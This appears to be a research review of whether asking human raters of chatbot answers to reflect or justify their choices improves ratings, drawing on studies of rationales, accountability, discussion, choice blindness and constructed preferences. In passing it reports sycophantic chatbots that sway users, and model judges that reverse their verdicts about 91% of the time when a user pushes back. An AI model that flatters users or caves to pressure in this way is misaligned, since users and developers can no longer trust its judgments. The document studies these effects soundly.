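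Morabito and colleagues recommend hiding the model's identity or measuring what raters expect, neither of which requires raters to deliberate. Annotators who compare two unlabelled answers already get most of the benefit of hiding the model's identity, but users who click thumbs up or down usually know which company's chatbot they are rating.

These four teams documented a problem that reflection might solve, but none of them tested this by asking some participants to reflect before rating and others to rate at once. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested a different remedy. In this preregistered experiment, 2,610 people used a sycophantic AI with no label or with one of three: a notice that it was an AI, a notice that it was sycophantic, or a notice that also described the effects of sycophancy. The labels changed how participants saw the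 AI and reduced their dependence on it, but it still influenced them as much as it did without a label. Reading a label takes far less thought than checking an answer, so deliberation might still work, but it would have to do more than make raters aware of the flattery.

### Quoting evidence for a rating

The best evidence that written justification improves ratings comes from research on web search. In *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020) hired workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to judge on a four-step scale how relevant a web page was to a search. In the standard version, workers gave only the judgment. In the rationale version, they also copied two or three sentences from the page to support it. In a third version, one worker gave a judgment and a rationale, and other workers read both and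 either confirmed or changed the judgment.

The researchers collected five judgments on each of 700 pages in each version, 10,500 in all, and compared them with existing reference judgments. In the table, a judgment counts as accurate if it agrees with the reference on whether the page was relevant at all. Agreement is again corrected for chance, and a score of 1 means perfect agreement.

| Version | Accuracy, single worker | Accuracy, five judgments combined | Agreement between workers |
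|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment only | 65% | 84% | 0.61 |
| Judgment with rationale | 80% | 92% | 0.79 |
| Judgment with rationale, then review | 85% (with one reviewer) | 96% | 0.85 |

Kutlu and colleagues ignored the copied sentences when they calculated the figures for the rationale version, so the judgments themselves were better. Giving a rationale added little time for experienced workers. Those who had done at least 20 of the tasks averaged 29 seconds with a rationale and 27 without, though newcomers took longer to get up to speed.

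This looks like the opposite of the jam study's result, but it is unclear how much of the improvement came from careful thought. Kutlu and colleagues suggest that workers who must find a supporting passage may read more closely and may also be less tempted to cheat, since finding a plausible quotation for a random answer is about as much work as doing the job properly. The experiment did not separate these two effects.

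A rough calculation shows how much cheating could explain. Suppose attentive workers are right 80% of the time with or without a rationale, and careless workers who click at random are right 50% of the time. If half the judgments in the standard version were careless, its accuracy would be

0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% = 65%

which is the figure the researchers found. Getting rid of the careless half would then account for the entire improvement, even if nobody thought any harder. Half is a lot, but the researchers had deliberately not screened workers by their past record, and a worker who called every page relevant would have been right 54% of the time. Careless workers may also have gone elsewhere. Both versions paid five cents, and the researchers acknowledge that some people may have avoided or abandoned the one that looked like more work.

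If asking raters for rationales works mainly by keeping out cheats, it will improve ratings of AI answers when a developer hires anonymous workers by the task. It will do much less when the raters are trained annotators, or users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down because they have an opinion.

The workers also had to quote text from the page, whereas the jam tasters could list whatever reasons came to mind. A page usually contains the evidence needed to judge its relevance. But the reassuring answer about warfarin and ibuprofen does not contain the evidence against it, so a rater who knows no pharmacology could copy out the line about taking ibuprofen with food and feel that she had justified her choice. Omissions are also hard to quote. In roughly 10% of cases, Kutlu's workers found no text on the page to support their judgment and typed a set phrase instead.

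CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, tried something similar with AI answers. Annotators read two long answers to a difficult question about a document, highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked boxes to say why, and then chose the better answer. This took 455 seconds a pair, only about 9% longer than the 419 seconds for a plain comparison, so most of the time evidently went on reading.

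The researchers had an AI rewrite the passages that annotators had marked as disliked, then trained a model to prefer the rewritten text. Human judges preferred this model's answers to those of a model trained on plain comparisons. The researchers did not test whether marking passages led annotators to choose the better answer more often. The improvement came from the extra information in the markings and the rewriting, and would have been possible even if the annotators' choices were no better than before.

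The markings suggest a possible bias. Annotators highlighted 1,303 passages they disliked and only 145 they liked. If people then choose according to what they have just marked, the answer with more faults that are easy to point to will tend to lose. Raters can find more to object to in the three-paragraph condolence note than in the three-sentence one, so this form might push them towards the plain note. In the earlier example, listing reasons pushed the rater towards the fuller note, because its strengths were easier to name. The effect of asking for a rationale may therefore depend on whether raters are prompted to praise or criticise.

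Developers sometimes take the reasons raters give as a sign that they judged well. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), an AI model classified annotators' reasons for preferring one answer over another. Annotators cited substantive qualities such as helpfulness or correctness in 90.1% of cases, style in 5.9%, and factors related to sycophancy in 1.4%. The researchers suggest that their instructions succeeded in focusing annotators on substance. They may be right, but annotators told to focus on substance would probably write about it whatever had swayed them, and few people would write that they preferred an answer because it flattered the user.

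### Having to answer to someone

A worker who copies out a sentence also gives someone a way to check her work. Psychologists call this accountability, the expectation that one may have to justify a judgment to another person. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999), a research review that predates chatbot ratings, concluded that accountability makes people think more carefully and self-critically only under specific conditions.

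For accountability to improve people's judgment, they have to learn about it before they make up their minds, and they must not know what the audience thinks. They also have to believe that the audience is well informed, wants an accurate judgment, cares how they reached it and has a legitimate reason to ask. If people know what the audience wants to hear, they tend to say it, and if they have already committed themselves to an answer, they tend to defend it. Lerner and Tetlock also found that accountability can make some errors worse. For example, people who want to seem thorough may give weight to irrelevant facts.

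Kutlu's workers met several of these conditions. They knew from the start that they would have to supply a quotation, and they had no obvious way to guess which answer the researchers expected for a given page. Wilson and Schooler's jam tasters did not expect to hand in their reasons, so they were not accountable to anyone. The two results may therefore be compatible. Writing reasons that nobody will see could mislead people about their own tastes, even if expecting to be checked could make them more careful about facts.

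Annotators of AI answers are somewhere in between. Those who worked on *HelpSteer3-Preference* knew in advance that they would have to explain their scores, which should encourage care. But they also had detailed instructions on what the developer valued. Knowing this does little harm for the warfarin answers, because the developer and everyone else want accuracy. For the condolence notes, an annotator who suspects that the company likes warm, generous prose may pick the fuller note and write a rationale to match. The developer would then see more agreement among raters but learn less about what the raters themselves prefer.

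Accountability also doesn't give raters knowledge they lack. A rater who expects a pharmacist to read her rationale has a strong motive to look up the two drugs, but if the rules or the interface don't let her, the added pressure can only make her worry more about her answer.

### Arguing with another rater

*Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), by the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, offers a more basic objection to asking raters to reason alone. It argues that the main function of reasoning is to persuade other people and to evaluate their arguments. Someone reasoning alone mostly finds support for what she already thinks, or, if she has no opinion yet, tends towards the option that is easiest to justify. She is much more critical of other people's arguments, so discussion corrects mistakes that people miss alone. *To make better decisions find people to argue with*, an article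 from the innovation foundation Nesta, makes a similar claim in strong terms. It says that most people fail a tricky reasoning problem alone, but all soon agree on the right answer once they can talk.

If Mercier and Sperber are right, writing a rationale alone should help little and exchanging arguments should help much more. Kutlu's results fit this only partly. Workers who wrote rationales alone were 15 percentage points more accurate than workers who wrote none, although some of that gain may reflect less cheating. Review by other workers added only a little accuracy for the same cost. One worker's judgment combined with four reviews gave 96% accuracy, against 92% for five workers who wrote rationales separately.

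*Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) tested a real exchange between workers. They had to decide whether a sentence implied that a person had lived in a certain place. This is harder than it sounds, because the official rules let workers infer that a national official lives in the country but not that a city official lives in the city. The researchers first taught the workers the rules and how to recognise a good argument. After everyone had answered alone, the researchers paired workers who disagreed and let them argue by instant message for as long as they liked.

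The comparison group used a method from *MicroTalk*, by Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues, in which a worker reads one counter-argument written earlier by someone else and may then change her answer. Discussion raised individual accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for reading a counter-argument. The difference was statistically significant, although only 38 workers took part in discussions and 12 were in the comparison group. The researchers also tried discussion on a word puzzle with seven to ten possible answers, and the accuracy of the 12 workers rose from 66.7% to 98.8%. That test had no comparison group, and workers earned a bonus if their final answer was correct.

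This appears to support Mercier and Sperber, but the two groups also spent different amounts of time on the task. A discussion took an average of 225 seconds of a worker's time, including some waiting for replies, while reading a counter-argument took 14. Workers averaged 7.7 discussions or 16.8 counter-arguments, so the discussion group spent about 29 minutes in total and the counter-argument group about four. Some of the improvement may have come from the extra time. A proper test of the theory would have needed a third group that spent 29 minutes going over its answers alone.

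Still, the transcripts suggest that arguments influenced workers' answers. In the task about where people lived, the researchers attributed 79% of changed answers to one worker convincing the other, and 18% to a worker learning more about the rules.

Chen and colleagues chose questions with right answers and gave their workers rules to cite. Two raters who disagree about the warfarin answers could benefit in the same way if one of them knows about the bleeding risk or thinks to look it up. If neither does, the more confident one may just persuade the other. Raters comparing the condolence notes have no rule to appeal to. They might notice things in each other's favourite note, or the more persuasive rater might talk the other out of a good preference.

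Arguments that nobody has checked can also sway people. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), annotators rated the plausibility of answers to common-sense questions, and their ratings shifted when they saw AI-written arguments for or against an answer. Exchanging arguments should therefore improve ratings when the better answer is also easier to defend, which is more likely when the answer concerns a drug interaction than when it is a letter of sympathy. It could make ratings worse if raters debate a chatbot that can argue well for any answer.

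### Making people stop before they accept an answer

Other researchers have built the pause into the software with cognitive forcing functions, which are steps in an interface that make people think before they can go on. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested it on AI advice with 199 people making choices about food. Some participants had to choose before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it and some had to ask for it. These participants followed wrong suggestions less often than people who simply received a suggestion with an explanation.

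Participants also gave their worst ratings to the designs that reduced this overreliance most. If a chatbot is evaluated by its users' approval, a feature that makes them more careful could therefore lower its score. However, the experiment measured decisions made with an AI's help, not how well people judge its answers.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) came much closer to testing how reflection affects ratings of AI answers. They had 214 people review the same five pieces of AI-written work, including an analysis of product reviews, a persuasive essay and tidied-up council minutes. Each piece came with the plan the AI had followed. For three of the five, the researchers had planted an error in the plan, such as a missing step, which carried over into the text.

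Participants first rated how ready the work was for use, from 1 to 5. One group then picked a step in the plan and identified what the AI had assumed when it chose that step. A second group named the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and the control group clicked a button to proceed. Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback, which the researchers checked to see whether the participant had spotted the error or correctly found none.

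People who had looked for assumptions changed their ratings more often than the control group, but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks. The changes were not necessarily improvements, since the researchers counted changes in both directions and judged accuracy from the written feedback.

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that looking for assumptions was the most effective way to reduce overreliance, which means accepting work that contains an error. Their main comparisons support a narrower claim. The assumptions group gave more accurate feedback and showed less overreliance than the group that imagined a step failing, but none of the three groups that reflected did significantly better than the control group on either measure. The group that imagined a step failing gave slightly less accurate feedback than the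 group that clicked the button, though that difference could easily be chance.

A second analysis, which adjusted for participants' backgrounds and the difficulty of each task, conflicts with the raw results. It reports that the assumptions group's odds of giving accurate feedback were 0.45 times the control group's, a significant disadvantage, although the assumptions group had the highest accuracy before adjustment. The adjusted analysis reverses the order of all four groups, and it also makes the tasks with planted errors look easier when the raw figures show they were harder. One possible explanation is a coding mistake that swapped accurate and inaccurate feedback. If so, the odds ratio would be 1/0.45, or about 2.2 in favour of looking for assumptions, and the experiment would be fairly good evidence for that kind of prompt. Otherwise, the prompt may have made feedback less accurate.

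Participants' own opinions are little help in deciding, because people can evidently feel that they are judging more carefully without judging more accurately. Participants rated the double exercise as more helpful than either exercise alone, although it produced no measurable advantage. In interviews with 12 other people who had tried each exercise and the plain button, none said that the plain button best supported critical thinking, and several said the questions gave structure to a task they had not known how to begin.

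The experiment is also a limited test of prompted reflection because everyone gave an immediate rating before the exercise, and some may have stuck to it. Lerner and Tetlock's review suggests that raters who have to reflect before committing to a rating might behave differently. The exercises also directed attention to the AI's plan, which an ordinary chatbot answer may not include, and neither exercise told participants to check a fact.

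A more direct test would randomly assign raters to compare pairs of AI answers either immediately or after reflecting, then check their choices against expert opinion and what the raters themselves later approve of. None of the studies described above did this. For the warfarin pair, researchers could simply count how many people in each group chose the warning.

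## The case that raters have no settled opinion to uncover

Critics and supporters of prompted reflection both assume that a rating can be right or wrong, judged against either the rater's own stable taste or the correct answer. On a third view, a rater comparing two condolence notes may have no opinion about them until someone asks. She forms one while answering, based on whatever she happens to notice, and then gives plausible reasons for it. If she reflects first, she will notice other things and may form a different opinion, but it will be no truer than the one she would have formed without reflecting.

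### Plausible reasons

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that people often cannot say what influenced their judgments. In one of their own studies, 52 passers-by in a shop looked at four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked directly, nearly everyone denied it had mattered.

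Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their judgments much as an onlooker would, by thinking of a plausible cause. In another study, students read a harrowing scene from a novel, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to how moving they found the scene. Yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact, and students who had not read it predicted much the same effect. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, people give the right reason when the real cause is also an obvious one, as it would be for a pharmacist judging the warfarin answers. A rater who praises a condolence note for its "clear structure" may just be repeating what people usually say about good writing.

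The stocking study has several weaknesses. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and they acknowledge that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Adair and Spinner similarly argued in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) that participants may have responded to what the situation seemed to demand. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the study has been over-interpreted, because knowing what caused a decision is different from being aware of making it. The stockings were also identical, so a shopper who had to name the best pair could only invent a difference.

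### Preferences that depend on the question

The psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed stronger evidence in *The Construction of Preference* (1995). In a study at a Las Vegas casino, he and Sarah Lichtenstein offered people pairs of bets like these, with chips worth 25 cents each:

- Safer bet: an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24
- Riskier bet: a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5

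The two bets are worth the same on average:

11/12 × 12 − 1/12 × 24 = 9 chips

2/12 × 79 − 10/12 × 5 = 9 chips

When people chose between two bets, they picked each about equally often. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer one asked more for the riskier one. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit this result with better incentives and controls, but the reversals persisted.

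Slovic's explanation is that the form of the question directs people's attention. Someone setting a price for a bet starts from the amount she could win and adjusts it downwards, usually too little, while someone choosing between bets pays more attention to the odds. He also reports that people give more weight to the most important attribute when they choose than when they make two options equal in value. In one experiment, 67% of people chose a road safety programme that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives.

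If Slovic's findings carry over to AI answers, a rater might give correctness more weight when comparing the two warfarin answers than when scoring each from 1 to 5. A rater might also prefer one condolence note in a comparison but give the other a higher score, and no factual check could show which result was right. Slovic quotes a baseball umpire on balls and strikes, "They ain't nothing till I call them", to illustrate the idea that a preference may not exist until someone asks for it.

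Slovic applies this idea mainly to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. Even for bets, the reversals eventually disappeared in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. He also sees a role for reflection. He endorses the view that survey designers should work like architects building something defensible, rather than archaeologists uncovering what is already there, and he suggests that a patient who works out a strong rationale for a treatment may regret the choice less. Such reflection could be worthwhile even if it created the preference, though the poster study shows that a few minutes of giving reasons can increase regret.

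### Switched jams and teas

If people often build their preferences as they answer, they might also accept a choice they never made. Psychologists call it choice blindness when people fail to notice that their choice has been switched. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the marketplace*, tested this on 180 shoppers at a tasting stand in a Swedish supermarket. Each shopper compared two jams by taste and two teas by smell, rated them from 1 to 10 and said which they preferred. The experimenters then asked them to try their favourite again and explain why they liked it better, but for either the jams or the teas, they secretly gave them the one they had not chosen. Each jar had a lid at both ends and a divider in the middle, so the experimenters could switch the contents by turning it over.

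About 14% of shoppers objected as soon as they tried the switched sample. Hall and colleagues also counted it as a detection if shoppers said later that they had noticed, or remarked that the sample seemed stronger or sweeter the second time. Even so, shoppers detected only a third of the switches. They noticed more when the samples were less alike, but still missed over half of the switches between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam. Those who missed a switch were about as confident in their choice as shoppers whose samples had not changed.

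Most shoppers said that the two samples were easy to tell apart, so an inability to taste the difference doesn't fully explain why they missed the switches. Weak preferences may be part of the explanation, since someone who likes both jams almost equally has little reason to object when she gets the other one. Shoppers detected more switches when they had rated the two jams further apart, but this was not true for the teas.

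Some people may also notice a switch and not mention it. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) had people choose between photographs on a computer, which sometimes showed them the rejected picture as their choice. Participants' pupils widened after a switch, as pupils do when people are surprised, whether or not they reported it. Grassi and colleagues conclude that people often detect the switch but hesitate to say so. A wider pupil does not show whether a person consciously noticed the switch, and in the first experiment only 11 people had usable data for switches that they never reported, even afterwards. Still, the result means that researchers cannot safely assume that people who say nothing missed the switch.

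### Switched AI answers

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the same trick with AI answers. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of short chatbot answers from a public dataset that the AI company Anthropic had used for RLHF research. They saw each pair side by side and picked the better answer. In half of the trials, a new page then showed a single answer, labelled as the one they had selected, and they had to explain why they preferred it. In four of these ten trials, the page showed the answer they had rejected.

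The workers objected to 18 of the 200 switches (9%), and 39 of the 50 workers never objected. Wu had language models sort the explanations by what they referred to, then checked the results manually.

| What the explanation referred to | Number of explanations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The switch itself | 18 | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| The answer the rater had chosen | 69 | "It went into further details on what Columbus wanted to do" |
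| The rejected answer now on the screen | 42 | "It provides a clear list of steps" |
| Nothing specific to either answer | 71 | "Good response. I like it" |

In the 42 cases, raters justified an answer they had rejected. One rater compared two answers about why Lucifer is known as the morning star and chose one that mentioned the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the moon and sun, and the rater praised it as "specific and accurate".

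A rater who can write this about an answer she rejected could also write it about one she chose, even if accuracy had not influenced her. Explanations of unnoticed switches were also about as long as ordinary ones and took about as long to write, so a developer would have had little reason to suspect them. A specific, sensible rationale is therefore weak evidence of why a rater chose an answer. The same doubt applies to the rationales in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, which raters also write after scoring.

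However, the experiment doesn't show how many ordinary rationales are wrong. Wu gave raters a false record of their own choice, which they had little reason to distrust. Unlike many professional annotators, they could not look back at the two answers side by side. They also explained themselves only after choosing. Listing reasons first might have shaped their choices, but the experiment cannot show whether for better or worse.

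Failing to notice a switched choice does not prove that the original choice was arbitrary, because Wu never asked raters to compare the same two answers again. Nine raters who had not objected during the task described the switching in a questionnaire afterwards, so some raters probably noticed it but were reluctant to complain. Many of the choices also seem to have been close or careless, since raters matched the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, and chance would give 50%.

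In a separate experiment, Wu tested how much unreliable ratings could harm training by randomly reversing some of the preferences in Anthropic's dataset and training reward models on the result. Reversing about 16% of the preferences halved the average gap between a small model's scores for preferred and rejected answers, while a larger model's gap halved at about 33%. But reversing 10% lowered the small model's accuracy at picking the preferred answer by less than one percentage point, so a routine accuracy check could easily miss the problem.

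Raters who have no opinion and pick at random would do less damage than these figures suggest, because they would still agree with the original label half the time. Reversing 16% of the labels is therefore equivalent to making about 32% of the ratings random. By the same reasoning, about two-thirds of all ratings would have to be random to halve the gap in the larger model.

Using language models as judges would not clearly solve the problem. When Wu falsely told 15 models that they had preferred the other answer, nine almost always corrected the claim. But when a user disagreed and urged them to reconsider, the typical model changed its judgment about 91% of the time.

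### Looking for unsettled opinions in existing ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues took a different approach and checked whether people in existing datasets judged the same thing the same way twice. They distinguish four types of response:

- A non-attitude comes from someone who has no preference but answers because the task requires it.
- A constructed preference depends on what stood out to the rater at the time.
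- A measurement artifact results from a fault in the process, such as a confusing task or a rater who did not read the answer.
- A genuine preference reflects the rater's values or tastes, though it may still be weakly formed.

To tell them apart, the researchers propose testing how stable a rater's answers are, including when the order of presentation changes. On a 100-point scale, one could calculate a rater's consistency over time as

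consistency = number of repeated items rated within 15 points / number of repeated items

Low consistency over time suggests non-attitudes, while sensitivity to wording suggests constructed preferences.

In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases where someone gave the same answer to the same prompt ratings at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person said "Hello" to a chatbot and rated the same friendly reply 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps because it can seem either balanced or evasive.

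These cases show that some ratings are unstable, but they do not show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers classified only inconsistent ratings. The researchers also judged for themselves whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that they classified every inconsistent rating of a greeting or a thank-you as a non-attitude. The same greeting might also deserve different scores at different points in a conversation.

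The most striking result supporting this view comes from PluriHarms, in which people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were, not how good its answers were. PluriHarms split the raters at the median by consistency, then simulated panels of five. Removing the less consistent half flipped the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

According to an appendix, verdicts flipped for 17 prompts when only the more consistent raters remained, but also for 11 when only the less consistent ones did. The more consistent raters were stricter, with harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, and a difference of that size can easily flip a borderline verdict. So the flips don't mean that raters without real opinions had spoiled almost a fifth of the verdicts.

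The researchers' measure of consistency in this analysis may favour strict raters. They compared how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied across random selections of prompts, rather than using repeated items. A rater who gives 100 to every request about self-harm therefore looks more consistent than one who gives 20 to a question about prevention and 90 to a request for methods, though the second rater may have a firm and sensible view. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

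A more direct test used three pairs of requests that asked for much the same thing in different words. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. Overall, 70.8% of the paired ratings differed by no more than 15 points, but 16.7% differed by more than 30.

### Opinions that are new but stable

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. Anyone who knows about the bleeding risk will prefer the warning about ibuprofen, however the question is worded. Even when neither answer is clearly better, a rater who wavers may be giving the developer useful information. If she picks the plain condolence note 75% of the time, she has a weak preference for it, which the usual reward-model formula represents as a score gap of about 1.1. But if her choice depends on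 something irrelevant, such as which note she read first, the reward model may learn from how the notes were presented.

A preference can also be newly formed and still be reliable. Someone who has never seen these two notes may generally like short notes and apply that preference here. She forms her opinion on the spot, but would reach the same one if asked again tomorrow.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found that people can also know what such choices are based on. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, each described by nine attributes, and then reported how much weight they had given to each attribute. The researchers estimated each participant's weights from the choices. The correlation between a participant's reported and estimated weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two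 studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. Observers who had seen all of a participant's choices were less accurate than the participant.

These results count against the broad claim that people merely guess at their reasons. But the participants had a labelled list of attributes in front of them, and in the studies of homes about half relied on only one attribute. It is probably harder to report how much the tone of a letter mattered. The experiment also does not show whether participants had these weights before they started or settled on them during the first few choices.

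Wu's results also contain some evidence of lasting opinions. Although only the substitute was on the screen, 69 explanations referred to the rater's original choice and 42 to the substitute. The raters who referred to their original choice may not have made it because of the details they remembered, but they were evidently not just inventing reasons for whatever was in front of them.

### Telling discovery from invention

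The papers by Wu and by Ghafouri and colleagues show that some ratings are unsettled. Neither paper compared immediate ratings with ratings given after reflection, so they don't show whether reflection would uncover an opinion or create one. A rater who switches from the fuller condolence note to the plain one after thinking about it may have discovered an existing preference or formed a new one.

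A researcher could learn more by giving groups of raters different but equally reasonable prompts. One group might list each note's strengths, another its faults, and a third might imagine receiving it. Suppose 50% of raters choose the plain note when they answer immediately. If about 70% choose it after each kind of reflection, reflecting may be helping raters notice a preference they overlook when they answer quickly. If 75% choose it after listing faults but only 40% after listing strengths, the result depends largely on the prompt.

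Agreement between the groups would not be conclusive, because all three prompts might share a bias, for example if brevity is easier to defend than warmth. The researcher would also need evidence of the raters' taste from before the experiment, such as condolence notes they had written or been glad to receive. If reflection uncovers an existing taste, choices made after reflecting should match that evidence better than immediate choices do.

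The preference should also last after the prompt's effect has faded, but that is not enough, because an invented preference can become a real one. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, describe earlier findings that people like a rejected option more, at least for a few seconds, once they believe they chose it. Wu cites work in which such changes carried over into later choices.

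The distinction matters much less for the warfarin answers, because looking up the drugs makes a rating more accurate whether or not the rater already had an opinion.

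## Whether the answer, the rater and the wording decide the effect

Listing reasons made the jam tasters agree less with experts, while copying out a supporting passage made Kutlu's web-search workers more accurate. Both results can be true if the effect of reflection depends on what people are judging, how much they know about it and what they have to write. Psychologists have tested all three factors, but with basketball games, posters, political policies and short puzzles, so any application of their results to AI answers is an inference.

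### Intuitive and analytic tasks

Some experiments had found that thinking about reasons before deciding made decisions worse, although decision researchers generally recommend careful analysis. McMackin and Slovic (2000), in *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, examined whether the type of task could explain this conflict. In their laboratory study, explicit reasoning made judgments worse, by an objective measure, on a task they called intuitive, but improved performance on one they called analytic.

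This is good evidence for a compromise between the two sides, because one team found both effects in one study, which makes differences between laboratories a less likely explanation. But any two tasks differ in many ways, such as familiarity or length, and comparing one task of each type can't show which difference was responsible.

The labels also need a definition that doesn't depend on the result. If a task counts as intuitive because listing reasons made people worse at it, no experiment could prove the theory wrong. Wilson and his colleagues' explanation of the poster study is more useful, because researchers can ask in advance whether the features that matter are easy to put into words and whether closer study would settle the question. The answer to both is usually no for a choice between two paintings and yes for a sum.

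### The medicines example in numbers

In the condolence example, new weights led a user away from the note she would have been happy to have sent. With the two medicines, the same kind of shift can lead a rater to the right answer. Suppose she scores each answer on fluency and correctness. Answer A, the reassuring one, gets 9 for fluency but only 3 for correctness, because she half remembers a warning about mixing these drugs. Answer B, the blunt warning, gets 5 and 9. Her overall rating is again a weighted average:

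rating = w × fluency + (1 − w) × correctness

If she rates at once, she gives fluency a weight of 0.7:

A = 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 3 = 7.2

B = 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 9 = 6.2

She prefers the dangerous answer. Now suppose that the form has her check the facts before she rates, and that this lowers the weight on fluency to 0.2:

A = 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.2

B = 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 9 = 8.2

The warning now wins easily. She would switch as soon as the weight on fluency fell below 0.6, so a much weaker prompt might have been enough.

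In both examples, the prompt changes the weights but not the individual scores. The shift did harm with the condolence notes because the user's usual weights were the standard for judging her choice. With the medicines, the standard is whether the two drugs together cause bleeding, which doesn't depend on anyone's weights. Moving away from her spontaneous judgment can therefore worsen a judgment of taste but improve a judgment of fact. It could also worsen a judgment of fact if the form only asked for reasons and she found the friendly tone easiest to write about, because she might then give fluency more weight.

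The example assumes that the rater can tell which answer is more correct. Someone who knows nothing about either drug might give both answers 7 for correctness. A's lead is then 4 × w, which is 2.8 points when fluency's weight w is 0.7 and 0.8 points when it is 0.2. Telling this rater to care more about correctness narrows the gap but cannot reverse it. She needs new information, so looking up the drugs is likely to help her more than thinking harder about the answers.

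### Predicting basketball games

An experiment by Halberstadt and Levine (1999) is evidence that giving reasons doesn't always help, even when a question has a right answer. They had self-described basketball experts predict the winners of the eight games in one round of the American college tournament, in 1995 and 1996. One group analysed each game and listed three reasons for each prediction. They told the other group to go with their gut feelings and avoid long analysis.

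*Basketball Knowledge Considered Harmful*, a chapter from a book on predicting this tournament, reports that the group that relied on intuition picked 70.4% of the winners and the group that listed reasons picked 65.2%, a statistically significant difference. Both groups did worse than the betting market, whose favourites won 78.1% of the time.

The difference is small in practice, at 5.6 correct predictions out of eight against 5.2. The experiment also covered only 16 games, and everyone in a given year predicted the same eight. If listing reasons made people more likely to back underdogs, a couple of surprise results could have put the reason-listers ahead. A statistical test can show that the difference is unlikely to be an accident of who took part, but not that it would hold for other games.

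There was also no group that made predictions without instructions, so some of the gap could have arisen because telling experts to trust their gut helped them, rather than because listing reasons hurt them. This matters for AI ratings because a rater who gives an immediate rating usually hasn't been told to avoid analysis.

Halberstadt and Levine suggested two explanations. The first is that the better forecasters tend to rely heavily on base rates, in this case each team's past record. Someone who has to give three reasons will think of more specific facts, such as an injured player or a clever coach, and may let them outweigh the record. The second is that experts have an automatic skill that conscious thought disrupts.

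Raters of AI answers could make the first of these mistakes. Suppose a rater knows that a chatbot gets one in five questions about drug interactions wrong. If she has to write three reasons for her rating, she'll probably write about features of the answer in front of her, such as its precise dose or sensible tone. The one-in-five error rate may be the best evidence she has, but it would be an odd reason to give for liking this answer because it applies equally to every answer.

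*Reflections on Conscious Reflection* (Halberstadt and Wilson, 2008) considers reflection separately for preferences, such as which team a person likes, and predictions, such as whether that team will win. Rating forms often don't distinguish the two. A rater who says which condolence note she prefers is reporting her taste. If the form asks which note would be more helpful to the user, she is predicting how a stranger will feel, and she may predict this badly even if she knows her own taste perfectly.

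### Where common AI answers might fall

Together, these studies suggest that reasons are most useful when they lead a rater to something that settles the question, and most harmful when the important features are hard to describe. The table applies this to four kinds of AI answer by inference, since nobody in these experiments judged any of them.

| Kind of answer | What could show which answer is better | Likely effect of listing reasons |
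|---|---|---|
| Code | Running it on test cases | Helpful if the rater traces or runs the code in order to explain it |
| Medical facts | A drug reference or a clinician | Helpful for raters who know or look up the facts, otherwise doubtful |
| Personal advice | Partly, what happens to the user afterwards | Uncertain, and perhaps similar to predicting games |
| Creative writing | The taste of the rater or the intended reader | Most likely to distort the rating |

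Code is near the analytic end because a rater who has to explain why a function fails usually has to find the faulty line. She could instead just write that the code looks tidy and has good comments. If the program is thousands of lines long, she may have little choice, and an automated test will be more informative than her reasons.

Medical questions, like coding questions, can have right answers. A rater can find a bug by reading a short function closely, but won't find the bleeding risk by rereading the reassuring answer about ibuprofen.

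Personal advice is the hardest kind of answer to classify. A rater can't look up whether a user should confront his sister about a loan, but some advice does turn out better than other advice. She has to predict what two people she has never met will do from a few details in the user's account. The sister's tone in one quoted message is easy to cite as a written reason, but how such conversations usually go may be a better guide, just as a team's record was in the basketball study.

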